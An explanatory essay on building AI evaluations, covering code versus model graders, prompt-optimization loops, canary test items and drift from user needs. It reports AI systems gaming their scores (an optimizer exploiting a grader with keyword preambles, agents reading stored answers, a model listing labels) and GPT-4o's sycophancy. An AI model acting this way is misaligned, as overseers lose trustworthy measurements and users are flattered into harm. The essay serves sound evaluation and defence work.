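In the shop's first round, the code check for the 30-day limit and the model grader's check for forbidden promises gave different verdicts on 70 of the 200 replies. Both verdicts could be correct because the checks tested different criteria. But a shop that uses code and a model grader to check the same criterion, or that lets a program accept changes automatically, has to decide which verdict counts when they disagree.

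### What each kind can settle

Code is the better choice for anything it can compute exactly, such as the number of words in a reply. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, found that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. They tested the model on 820 pairs of writing instructions and texts. Each instruction combined requirements that code can check, such as length, with requirements about tone or topic.

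| Method, using GPT-4.1 | Bad texts passed, of 429 | Good texts failed, of 391 |
|---|---|---|
| One model call for the whole instruction | 347 | 2 |
| The model checks each requirement separately | 81 | 49 |
| Code checks what it can, the model checks the rest | 23 | 18 |

The last 23 errors occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the text while copying it into the checking code. A team can prevent this by giving the code the stored reply directly. Code can also miscount by itself. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a checker that counted eight sentences in a five-sentence reply because the reply also contained program code with full stops in it.

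Code is poorly suited to checking criteria about meaning. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to say nothing negative about the goods, and an engineer writes a list of forbidden words such as "bad" and "poor". The check would reject "not a bad choice for winter" but accept "most people send those boots back". A longer list would have the same problem. GPT-4o mini made this mistake in Su and colleagues' tests when it checked whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". It miscategorized requirements in 508 of the 820 instructions, and the combined method then did worse than a single model call. The shop has only a few criteria, so a person can decide which ones code should check.

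Some criteria need both code checks and model graders. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes contract reviews in which a system had to quote the passage that broke a rule. A code check divided the number of distinct words shared by the quotation and the reference passage by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and required a score of at least 0.5. The check failed correct quotations that left out the preamble.

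Suppose the shop's policy says, "If a customer buys an item in a sale, the shop will exchange it but will not give a refund." That sentence has 17 different words. The accurate quotation "the shop … will not give a refund" contains seven of them, so it scores 0.41 and fails. A misquotation that repeats the whole sentence but leaves out "not" scores 0.94 and passes. It would be better for code to check that each quoted piece occurs in the policy, and for a model to check that the piece is the relevant one.

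A model can do about as well as code if the question is precise enough. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents on calls about electricity bills. Their code had to recognise "sixty-five fifty-two" as a sum of money, and it sometimes mistook a postal code for a quantity. They gave two model graders the same 744 checks, each with the exact value to look for and the part of the call to search. Both models agreed with the code about 99% of the time. In the disagreements, the model was right seven times and the code eight. All the code's mistakes came from parsing speech, while the models missed evidence or gave inconsistent verdicts.

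### Which way the errors go

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on mathematics answers in which code rejected fewer correct answers than a model grader did, despite code's reputation for rejecting too much. Code rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model grader rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, which fits models' reputation for accepting too much.

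The survey also includes many exceptions. Tests for computer programs often accept wrong programs because they try too few inputs. One trained grader accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it.

Wrong rejections are easy to mistake for failures of the product. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its checking code, of which 24 rejected correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a test of reproducing scientific results. One faulty check rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it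 scored 95%.

### Ways to combine them

The simplest combination is a gate, in which a model grades only the outputs that pass the code check. In the shop's first round, 40 replies failed the code check, so a gate would have avoided 40 of the 200 grading calls without changing the score. The model's review can still lower pass rates substantially. *More with Less* (2026) used code to compile and run translated scientific programs and check their output. When a model then reviewed the results, pass rates fell by between 8.3% and 17.3%.

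A gate also lets every wrong rejection by the code stand, including rejections of the shop's replies that say "thirty days". In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead let a model overturn the code's rejections. When their code accepted a mathematics answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but it rejected 14% of correct answers. Training a model with the combined grader raised its average test score from 55.0 to 57.3. However, some graders with extra training for this job did better on labelled answers but were easier for the model being trained to exploit.

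Code can also leave a case undecided. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), code labels a program secure or insecure only when there is positive evidence, and a model decides the rest. When the verdicts serve as rewards in training, the system uses only those from code, because rewarding an insecure program would do more harm than leaving a case open. The shop's code could fail any reply that contains neither "30" nor "thirty" and send the others to the model. The model would judge both "thirty days to return them" and "the money can take 30 days".

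Weighted sums give partial credit. Anthropic points out that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay the refund is better than one that fails immediately. But high marks on other checks can offset a serious fault, as with the polite reply that scored 5 out of 10 despite its forbidden promise. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which generates simulated work tasks, combines code and model checks by weight but caps the total when an output crosses a "red line". If the forbidden promise triggered a cap of 2, the polite reply would score 2 instead of 5.

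A model can also use code as a tool. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave a model access to a set of generated code checks, which raised its accuracy by up to 17 points. The model still makes the final decision, however, and may ignore the checks' results.

Reporting each check's results separately avoids having to weight them. The shop's report would show that 40 replies fail only the limit check and 30 fail only the promises check. An optimizer still needs a rule for choosing between versions, but a person can see which part of the score changed.

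### Wahi's ten test suites

Wahi's September 2026 field report describes several months of running loops that rewrote prompts. Nine of the ten test suites covered legal and commercial documents, and the tenth rated the quality of code in 54 software repositories. The report describes twelve kinds of failure (eleven, according to its summary).

In one early loop, an optimizer rewrote the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5 and kept whichever version brought the ratings closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The model then returned prose with no ratings, and the scoring code filled in a 3 wherever one was missing. The original ratings had been scattered 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference on average. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the placeholder. Wahi later lists this among the changes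 that automatic safeguards stopped, but according to the account of the incident, only a human audit caught it.

Another failure came from incorrect reference labels. Human reviewers had decided whether contract clauses broke the rules, and a program converted their decisions into labels. If a record lacked a certain piece of text, the program entered "no violation", even when the reviewer's comment described one. An agreement without mandatory tax clauses was therefore labeled compliant. When the system under test correctly reported the missing clauses, the grader marked this as an error, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the system's prompt.

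A third loop exploited the model grader, which compared the system's reasons with a reviewer's and favoured certain keywords. The optimizer made the system open every explanation with a stock preamble full of these keywords. The reasoning score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding defects. The gap was visible because the suite scored detection and quotation separately. An average of the three scores would have risen by 19 points from the wording alone.

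In some early runs, agents scored 100% by reading stored answers, while clean runs on the same suites scored between 35% and 89%.

The model graders also made mistakes of judgement. One gave 4 out of 5 to a library that silently discarded errors and had passwords written into its code, and described the error handling as defensive. Another failed a system for not flagging a stray semicolon, even though it had flagged an illegal 36-month contract term.

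### Six rounds of tuning a grader

Wahi also tried to make the code-quality grader agree better with its reference scores:

| Round | Change to the grader's instructions | Exact matches, of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
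| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for similar leaks in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Only the last change, in round 6, raised exact agreement above its starting point. It put the reasons before the score. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a score that comes first cannot depend on the reasons written after it. Round 6 kept the wording of round 5's rubric, so the new order accounts for the five matches gained over round 5, though the gain over the original rubric was only three.

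Asking for reasons first takes little extra effort and is worth trying, but these figures are weak evidence that it helps. Even if those five repositories were the only ones where the grader switched between right and wrong, two equally good prompts would produce a result this one-sided about one time in 16.

The reference scores are a further problem. Senior engineers scored 15 of the repositories. A model scored the other 39, after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. For most of the suite, agreement therefore means agreement with another model, as Wahi acknowledges.

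The grader matched the engineers' scores on 12 of the 15 repositories used for tuning, or 80%. It had 28 matches overall, so it must have matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but it could also come from the change of labeller, and the data can't separate the two.

### Should a mechanical check overrule the model?

Wahi's argument for giving fixed rules the final say runs roughly as follows:

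1. An optimizer will exploit any consistent error in the score it is trying to raise.
2. Model graders make consistent errors, and rewriting their instructions doesn't reliably remove them.
3. A mechanical check applies a fixed rule, so no wording can persuade it.
4. So when a mechanical check rejects a change, a model's approval should not save it.

The evidence on overfitting to the grader supports the first premise, but it also applies to code. The default grade of 3, the faulty label conversion and the word-overlap threshold were all ordinary code. Another piece of code, a scoring script, crashed when a system returned correct findings as a list, so a sound change scored zero.

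The examples of lenient grading are convincing evidence for the second premise, but the six rounds of tuning are much less convincing. Other teams have had more success with instructions. At MagicSchool, rewriting the rubrics appears from the records to have reduced false alarms more than any other change.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also relies on the third premise when it recommends code wherever a fixed check exists. Eloquence doesn't affect a search for "30 days", but an optimizer can still satisfy the check by adding "the money can take 30 days" to every reply. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic test in which models had to find a general rule, but the code checked only whether they had labelled the examples correctly. One trained model just listed the labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

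The conclusion is still reasonable for the checks that Wahi's system uses. They inspect each proposed edit to a prompt, for instance by counting the changes, and can only reject it; they don't grade answers. Mistakenly rejecting an edit loses one possible improvement, which is less serious than approving an edit that damages the product. It therefore makes sense to give a veto to a check that is mostly accurate and takes little compute. The same reasoning doesn't justify letting a crude keyword search decide whether a reply misleads a customer.

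In practice, the mechanical checks don't have the last word either. After applying an edit, the system retests the prompt and keeps the edit if the pass rate on the training items hasn't fallen. In the two suites with free-form answers, a model grader determines that pass rate. An edit that leads this grader to pass bad answers can get through every mechanical check and stay in the prompt.

The system logged 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds. Six were edits that passed the mechanical checks and a model's review but lowered the pass rate on retesting, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The log is therefore at least as much evidence for retesting as for mechanical checks. It doesn't measure how much the safeguards helped overall, because there was no comparison with loops that lacked them.

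### Held-out items, limits on edits and separate roles

Wahi's system sets aside a fixed group of test items at the start and reveals only the overall pass rate on them. Most suites had fewer than 20 items, too few to set any aside. The largest had 100. On that suite, one optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training items and by 10.5 points, or two items, on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this unlikely to be a coincidence, but rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one item.

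Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, apply the same precaution to a grader. They build it from small detectors of particular faults, tune it on ten labelled items and audit it on other items they didn't use to build or tune it. People can inspect each detector, which they can't do with a model's judgement.

Limits on prompt edits make it harder to memorise the test. Each round may normally change up to two instructions and add one example. Code also rejects edits that tell the system to read files or run commands, and checks that the prompt still works and asks for the same output format. New examples must use placeholders for names and dates. A model looks for runs of about ten words copied from a test item, although code could do this exactly.

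Wahi uses a model to judge whether a rule comes from the shop's policy or only fits a test question, since the rule's wording may not reveal this. A ban on specific numbers would reject valid rules such as "Refund unused full-price goods within 30 days", which comes from the policy and would still be right if the shop replaced every test question. By contrast, "Refuse refunds on boots bought on Monday" fits only one test question.

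The system also divides the work among models. One diagnoses failures but may not write prompt text, a second drafts an edit, and a third reviews it. Only a coordinating agent can run tests or change the prompt. This division keeps a model from approving and applying its own edit, but it doesn't make the reviewer reliable. The drafting model gets up to three attempts and retains the reviewer's objections, so it may learn to produce edits the reviewer will approve rather than better ones.

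The checks also have to match the instructions. Wahi's shared guidelines allowed three new examples per round while the code allowed one, and two rejections seem to have come from this mismatch.

Running mechanical checks first also saves tokens (the pieces of text that models process). On the suite of 100, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million. A mechanical check uses no tokens, and each time it stops a broken prompt it saves a full test run.

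### Tests that no honest system can pass

One of Wahi's safeguards was originally a mistake in the answer key for one of 47 contract tests. The key required the system to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation, which no sensible reading of the contract would support. Several runs scored 100%, which showed that something was wrong, because a perfect score required giving that answer.

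Wahi now plants such an item in a suite and calls it a canary, a term from computer security. A perfect score triggers an audit before the loop accepts anything. The shop could include an ordinary question about postage whose answer key requires the words "blue heron". If the assistant passes, it has probably seen the key, or the grader is passing replies without applying the criterion. The shop should exclude the item from the pass rate and hide it from the optimizer, which might otherwise instruct the assistant to mention blue herons.

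The method can detect a leak that nobody has thought of, but it misses cheating that doesn't involve the planted item. It wouldn't have caught the keyword preamble, and a system that copied only some of the answers could escape detection.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends a related trap that doesn't require an impossible question. The team hides a random value in the test environment, where a system does not need to look to complete its task legitimately. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) consists of tasks that a model can pass only by exploiting the tests.

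The team has to record which items are impossible, because items are often impossible by accident and look like hard ones. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 computer tasks that no agent had passed honestly. For 78, the reference solution passed and the checks found no other fault. Of the rest, 14 had reference solutions that failed, eight suffered mainly from technical breakdowns, four could be passed only by getting around the checker, and 21 had too little evidence to classify.

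### What Anthropic recommends for agents

Anthropic's January 2026 guide advises teams to make every task passable and to write a reference solution that passes all the graders. If an agent fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the guide recommends checking the task for faults before blaming the agent. A team can follow this advice and still use a canary, as long as it plants the canary knowingly and keeps it apart from the ordinary tasks.

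The guide also recommends code where possible and models where necessary, but sets no general rule that code overrules a model. Each task can require every grader to pass, use a weighted score, or combine these methods. In the guide's refund example, code checks the records and a model judges the conversation, so the two rarely conflict.

Anthropic warns against using code to check that an agent followed an exact sequence of steps, since agents often find valid routes that the test's designer didn't expect. For model graders, it recommends grading each quality in a separate call and letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough evidence. The shop could send the replies marked "Unknown" to the support manager.

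The guide does not treat any score as final until someone has read some of the agents' logs. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports a case from Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. A new model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis test. Before sharing the result, Buleandra read the logs and found that the new model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a bug in the test code. After he fixed the bug, much of the gain disappeared.

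## Drift from what users need

A score can be free of luck, grading errors and bugs in the test code and still be a poor guide to whether customers get what they need. For example, a customer whose new boots pinch wants a pair that fits, but the shop's checks pass any reply that states the 30-day limit and makes no forbidden promise, even if it doesn't explain how to get a larger size before the last pair sells.

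This gap between the score and what users need has existed since the team wrote its first criteria, and the team could have found it by spending a morning reading old emails. Drift from what users need happens after launch, when new gaps open because customers start asking for different things, the shop changes what it offers or the assistant takes on new tasks, but the tests stay the same. Unlike criteria drift, it starts outside the grading. A team can close many of the original gaps by studying its users once, but it has to keep studying them to notice drift.

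### How every score can rise

Suppose the shop opens a returns desk in town in March, and nobody updates the test questions from January (the figures are invented):

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the test questions | 65% | 85% |
| Share of customers' questions of the kinds in the test | 90% | 60% |
| Good replies to those questions | 65% | 85% |
| Good replies to all other questions | 50% | 20% |
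| Good replies overall | 63.5% | 59% |

The held-out score rises too, because the held-out questions come from the same January batch. The second grader's score also rises. The improvement is real, and at least 81% of customers' questions would now get a good reply if they were still asking the same ones. But 40% of their questions are now about the desk or other new subjects, and the assistant has no information about these. One of the optimizer's best changes in February was a line telling the assistant to give the warehouse's postal address. In June, because of that line, the assistant sends people to the post office even when they live beside the desk.

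### What 21 researchers noticed

Even thorough tests can, from the start, miss some of what users need. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a profile of a researcher's knowledge, style and opinions from papers the researcher has chosen. For each question, it proposes ways to tailor the answer, such as adding a section on metrics, then writes a report that follows the proposals the researcher accepts.

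The researchers first tested MyScholarQA with simulated users, each based on one author's published papers. The test set had 291 question-user pairs, and a model graded the results. MyScholarQA's reports scored higher than those of five other systems on three of five measures.

Then 21 computer science researchers who already used such tools each spent 90 minutes with it, thinking aloud. They brought five papers and three questions of their own. They were satisfied in 73% of 1,044 judgments. Balepur and colleagues sorted the complaints and found nine common faults. Profiles had errors in the terminology of a person's field, or generalized from one paper to all of the person's work. Many proposals would have narrowed the search too far, and many reports were too vague to be useful.

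Balepur and colleagues' offline tests measured how often reports followed the proposals, so their claim that the tests could detect none of the nine faults is a little too strong. One of those faults was that the report ignored part of an accepted proposal. But some less common complaints were about things only the user could know, such as a profile entry that was accurate but unimportant to them.

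The researchers also checked whether model graders could have predicted the complaints. For each common fault, they took the outputs that users had disliked for that reason and matched each with two that the same user had liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two times in three. Four model graders were given the same materials as the users, plus six examples, and none did significantly better than that guess. The test could have missed a modest amount of skill, because with 50 examples, the minimum for testing a fault, a grader would have needed more than 80% accuracy to clearly beat that guess. Still, the result makes it unlikely that any of the four could replace the users.

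### What a complaint can add

If graders can't predict what users will dislike, a complaint may contain information that the models in the loop lack. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by having a model plant four types of error in good answers to 500 hard questions about subjects such as software and mathematics, which produced 2,000 faulty answers. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Another model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with simulated feedback that explained the fix and once without. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 complaints that users made in real conversations with chatbots.

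Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions. The last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so a good grader should always prefer the revision with feedback.

| Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Grader preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% | 55% |
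| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The grader could also declare a tie, which counts as a miss here, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

These figures don't fully support the paper's title. Gemini fixed 86% of the planted errors without help, and the simulated feedback revealed the solution. Still, saying only that the answer was wrong also helped, raising the rate to 90% for Gemini and from 49% to 60% for Qwen. The results for real complaints are less reliable. A model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and on 63 of these cases its judgments agreed poorly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors).

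Gemini 3 Flash graded pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one revision had fixed the error. It picked the correct revision 88% of the time when it could fix the error itself without feedback, but 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. A grader that misses a fault in the shop's reply may therefore also miss the correction in a new version. If a customer's complaint led to the new version, the manager should compare the two replies instead of relying on the grader.

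Not every complaint should become a test question, though. A model that screened the real complaints classified only 48% as applying to everyone who asked the same thing. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan, the complaint reflects their own needs, and the recipe may be fine for others.

### Predicting A/B tests

An A/B test gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. It can take weeks, so a model that predicted the winner would save time. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tried this on 330 real tests of web pages. Gemini 3 Flash received screenshots of the old and new versions and produced 16 to 20 votes on which had won. Dooskin's company sells such predictions, but it fixed its hypotheses and decision rules in advance and published mostly negative results.

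The new page had won 76% of the tests in the collection that had a recorded winner. Companies test changes they expect to work, and the people who compile such collections like to show successes. Anyone who always picks the new page will therefore be right about three times in four. Cohen's kappa corrects for this advantage, and Gemini's was only 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.25. Many of the recorded winners were also doubtful, because 44% came from tests without a statistically significant result. On tests with a significant result, kappa was 0.11 and the interval included zero.

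A smaller set shows how misleading accuracy can be when one outcome is much more common. Gemini's votes were unanimous on 33 of the 109 tests Dooskin had reserved for a final check. It was right on 25 of them, or 76%. But the new page had won 31 of the 33, so always picking it would have scored 94%. Gemini chose the old page six times and was wrong every time, and it missed both of the old page's real wins. Its kappa was −0.10.

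Dooskin had found a more promising kappa of 0.31 by counting only the half of the tests on which Gemini's votes were lopsided enough. That threshold was one of four Dooskin compared after seeing the results, and the 33 unanimous calls were too few to confirm or refute that agreement is higher when votes are lopsided.

Fifteen human practitioners did no better. They judged 50 tests, half of which the old page had won, and were right 48.5% of the time. Screenshots may not contain enough information to predict what visitors will do. Prediction may be easier with richer material. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes business strategies, and reports a correlation of 0.67 between a model's overall grades for the strategies and their results in live tests.

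### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, offline tests, A/B tests and expert opinions conflicted on an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company launched the update but withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

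The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model in training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Evidence before launch | Result | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, including those of behaviour | A test for sycophancy |
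| A/B tests | The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it | A measure detailed enough to reveal sycophancy |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | An explicit warning about sycophancy; some were more concerned about tone and style |

OpenAI weighed the figures against the testers' unease and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

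The Decoder, summarising reporting by The New York Times, says that the winning candidate did well because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had called it too sycophantic and warned against the release. OpenAI's account says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates first. The case is a reason to take testers' unease seriously, but one case can't establish how often such unease is justified, and companies rarely publish accounts of launches that worried testers but turned out fine.

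Both kinds of gap contributed. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, so the lack of a test for it was a gap from the start. But the company also said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. An assistant that agrees with everything does more harm in those conversations, for example when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage.

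### Live signals have their own faults

The GPT-4o case gives reason to doubt that live data will correct a loop's scores, because the live data supported the launch. Other evidence also suggests that people reward answers that may not be good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs, had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated a strongly sycophantic assistant 4.47 out of five for respect and an objective one 3.66.

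A customer who wants to return clearance boots might well give a thumbs-up to the reply "I'm sure we can sort something out". When the shop refuses the refund a week later, the rating stays in the records as a success.

Most customers leave no rating. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 customers get a good reply and 300 get a bad one. If 5% of those who got a good reply click thumbs-up and 2% of those who got a bad one click thumbs-down, the shop receives 35 positive ratings and six negative ones. Its approval rate is 85%, although only 70% of customers got a good reply.

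So live signals are proxies too, but they have different weaknesses from a grader's score, and from one another:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Faults that nobody thought to test, with a real example | Customers who leave quietly or don't know that the answer was wrong |
| Edits, if staff check replies before sending them | The exact words that someone thought needed changing | The reason for the change, and faults that the editor overlooks |
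| Abandoned tasks | Where customers give up | Whether they gave up or already had what they needed |
| A/B tests | Whether a change caused a difference in what customers do | Outcomes that nobody measures or that appear after the test ends |
| Interviews | What people were trying to do, and why a reply didn't help | How common the problem is, and whether people are right about what would help them |

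An A/B test also compares only the versions it includes, as when Netflix tested explanations against no explanations. Anthropic points out that such tests reveal little about why a measure changed unless someone can also read the conversations.

Complaints have twice led Anthropic to problems that its tests had missed. In August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude. At first the reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company eventually found three bugs, one of which affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

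The second case involved the coding assistant Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added in April 2026, that limited the length of the assistant's messages. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing, but after users complained, it found a 3% drop on a broader set of tests.

Another change made the assistant think less by default so that it answered sooner. The tests correctly showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged which mattered more to its users. Most users kept the new default even though they could change it, while others complained until Anthropic reversed it. A team that counted only how many people changed the setting would have concluded that users were content.

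### Detecting drift

The support manager already reads forty replies a week. If these are a random sample of the week's real conversations, a subject that makes up 5% of customers' questions has about an 87% chance of appearing at least once. Writing down each customer's goal before grading the reply helps the manager notice needs that the existing criteria leave out.

The shop can also sort recent questions by type, as with its old emails, and compare the mix with the test set:

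| Type of question | Test set | Customers in June |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 40% | 25% |
| Sale items | 40% | 25% |
| Exchanges | 20% | 10% |
| Returns desk and other new subjects | 0% | 40% |

Half the sum of the differences is 40%, which is the share of the test set that the shop would have to replace to match its customers' questions. Small differences will occur by chance. The comparison misses cases where the question stays the same but the best answer changes. For example, the best answer to "How do I return these boots?" has changed since January because the desk is now open, so someone has to review the expected answers as well.

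Some companies keep their tests close to real use by rebuilding them regularly. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes a test set that the maker of the coding tool Cursor draws from its own engineers' sessions and refreshes every few months. The typical task has roughly doubled in size since the first version, so the original tasks would now match the engineers' work poorly. However, the engineers may not work the way Cursor's customers do. The company also runs live experiments, which catch changes that look correct to a grader but make the tool worse to use. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes tests at the video-editing company Descript that are built from users' own projects and guided by signs of user dissatisfaction.

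The most demanding check is whether past gains in the score led to better outcomes for users. A grader that agrees with people about individual replies may still fail this check. For example, an instruction to state the 30-day limit in every reply could raise the pass rate by ten points, with every grade correct, and leave the number of disputes unchanged. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, calls the property a team needs "trial-level surrogacy", meaning that across many product changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on users.

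A team can test for this drift by comparing the change in the offline score with the change in the live outcome across its past A/B tests. Schultzberg did this for 183 changes in an archive of tests from the website Upworthy. The relationship was weak even though both changes were measured precisely, and none of the changes qualified under a rule for deciding which could skip an A/B test. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) plots several offline measures against the results of live experiments, and none of the relationships shown was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

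Noise can also make a relationship look weaker than it is. If half the variation in each measured change is random, and the errors are independent, a true correlation of 0.8 will look like 0.4. Schultzberg's method therefore subtracts the known noise before estimating the relationship. A team can also mislead itself by adjusting its predictions after seeing the results. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) prevents this by setting the formula and recording the offline results before any user sees the change.

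A small shop can't run many such experiments. It would need about 6,000 customers in each group to detect a drop from 20% to 18% in the share who have to write again. It will learn more from reading conversations and calling a few customers whose refunds it refused.

When the shop does update its test questions, the score will probably fall. In June, switching to a test set that matched customers' questions would lower the pass rate from 85% to about 59%, with no change to the assistant. The team should run January's instructions on the new questions too. Otherwise, someone may conclude that five months of work made the assistant worse and undo it.
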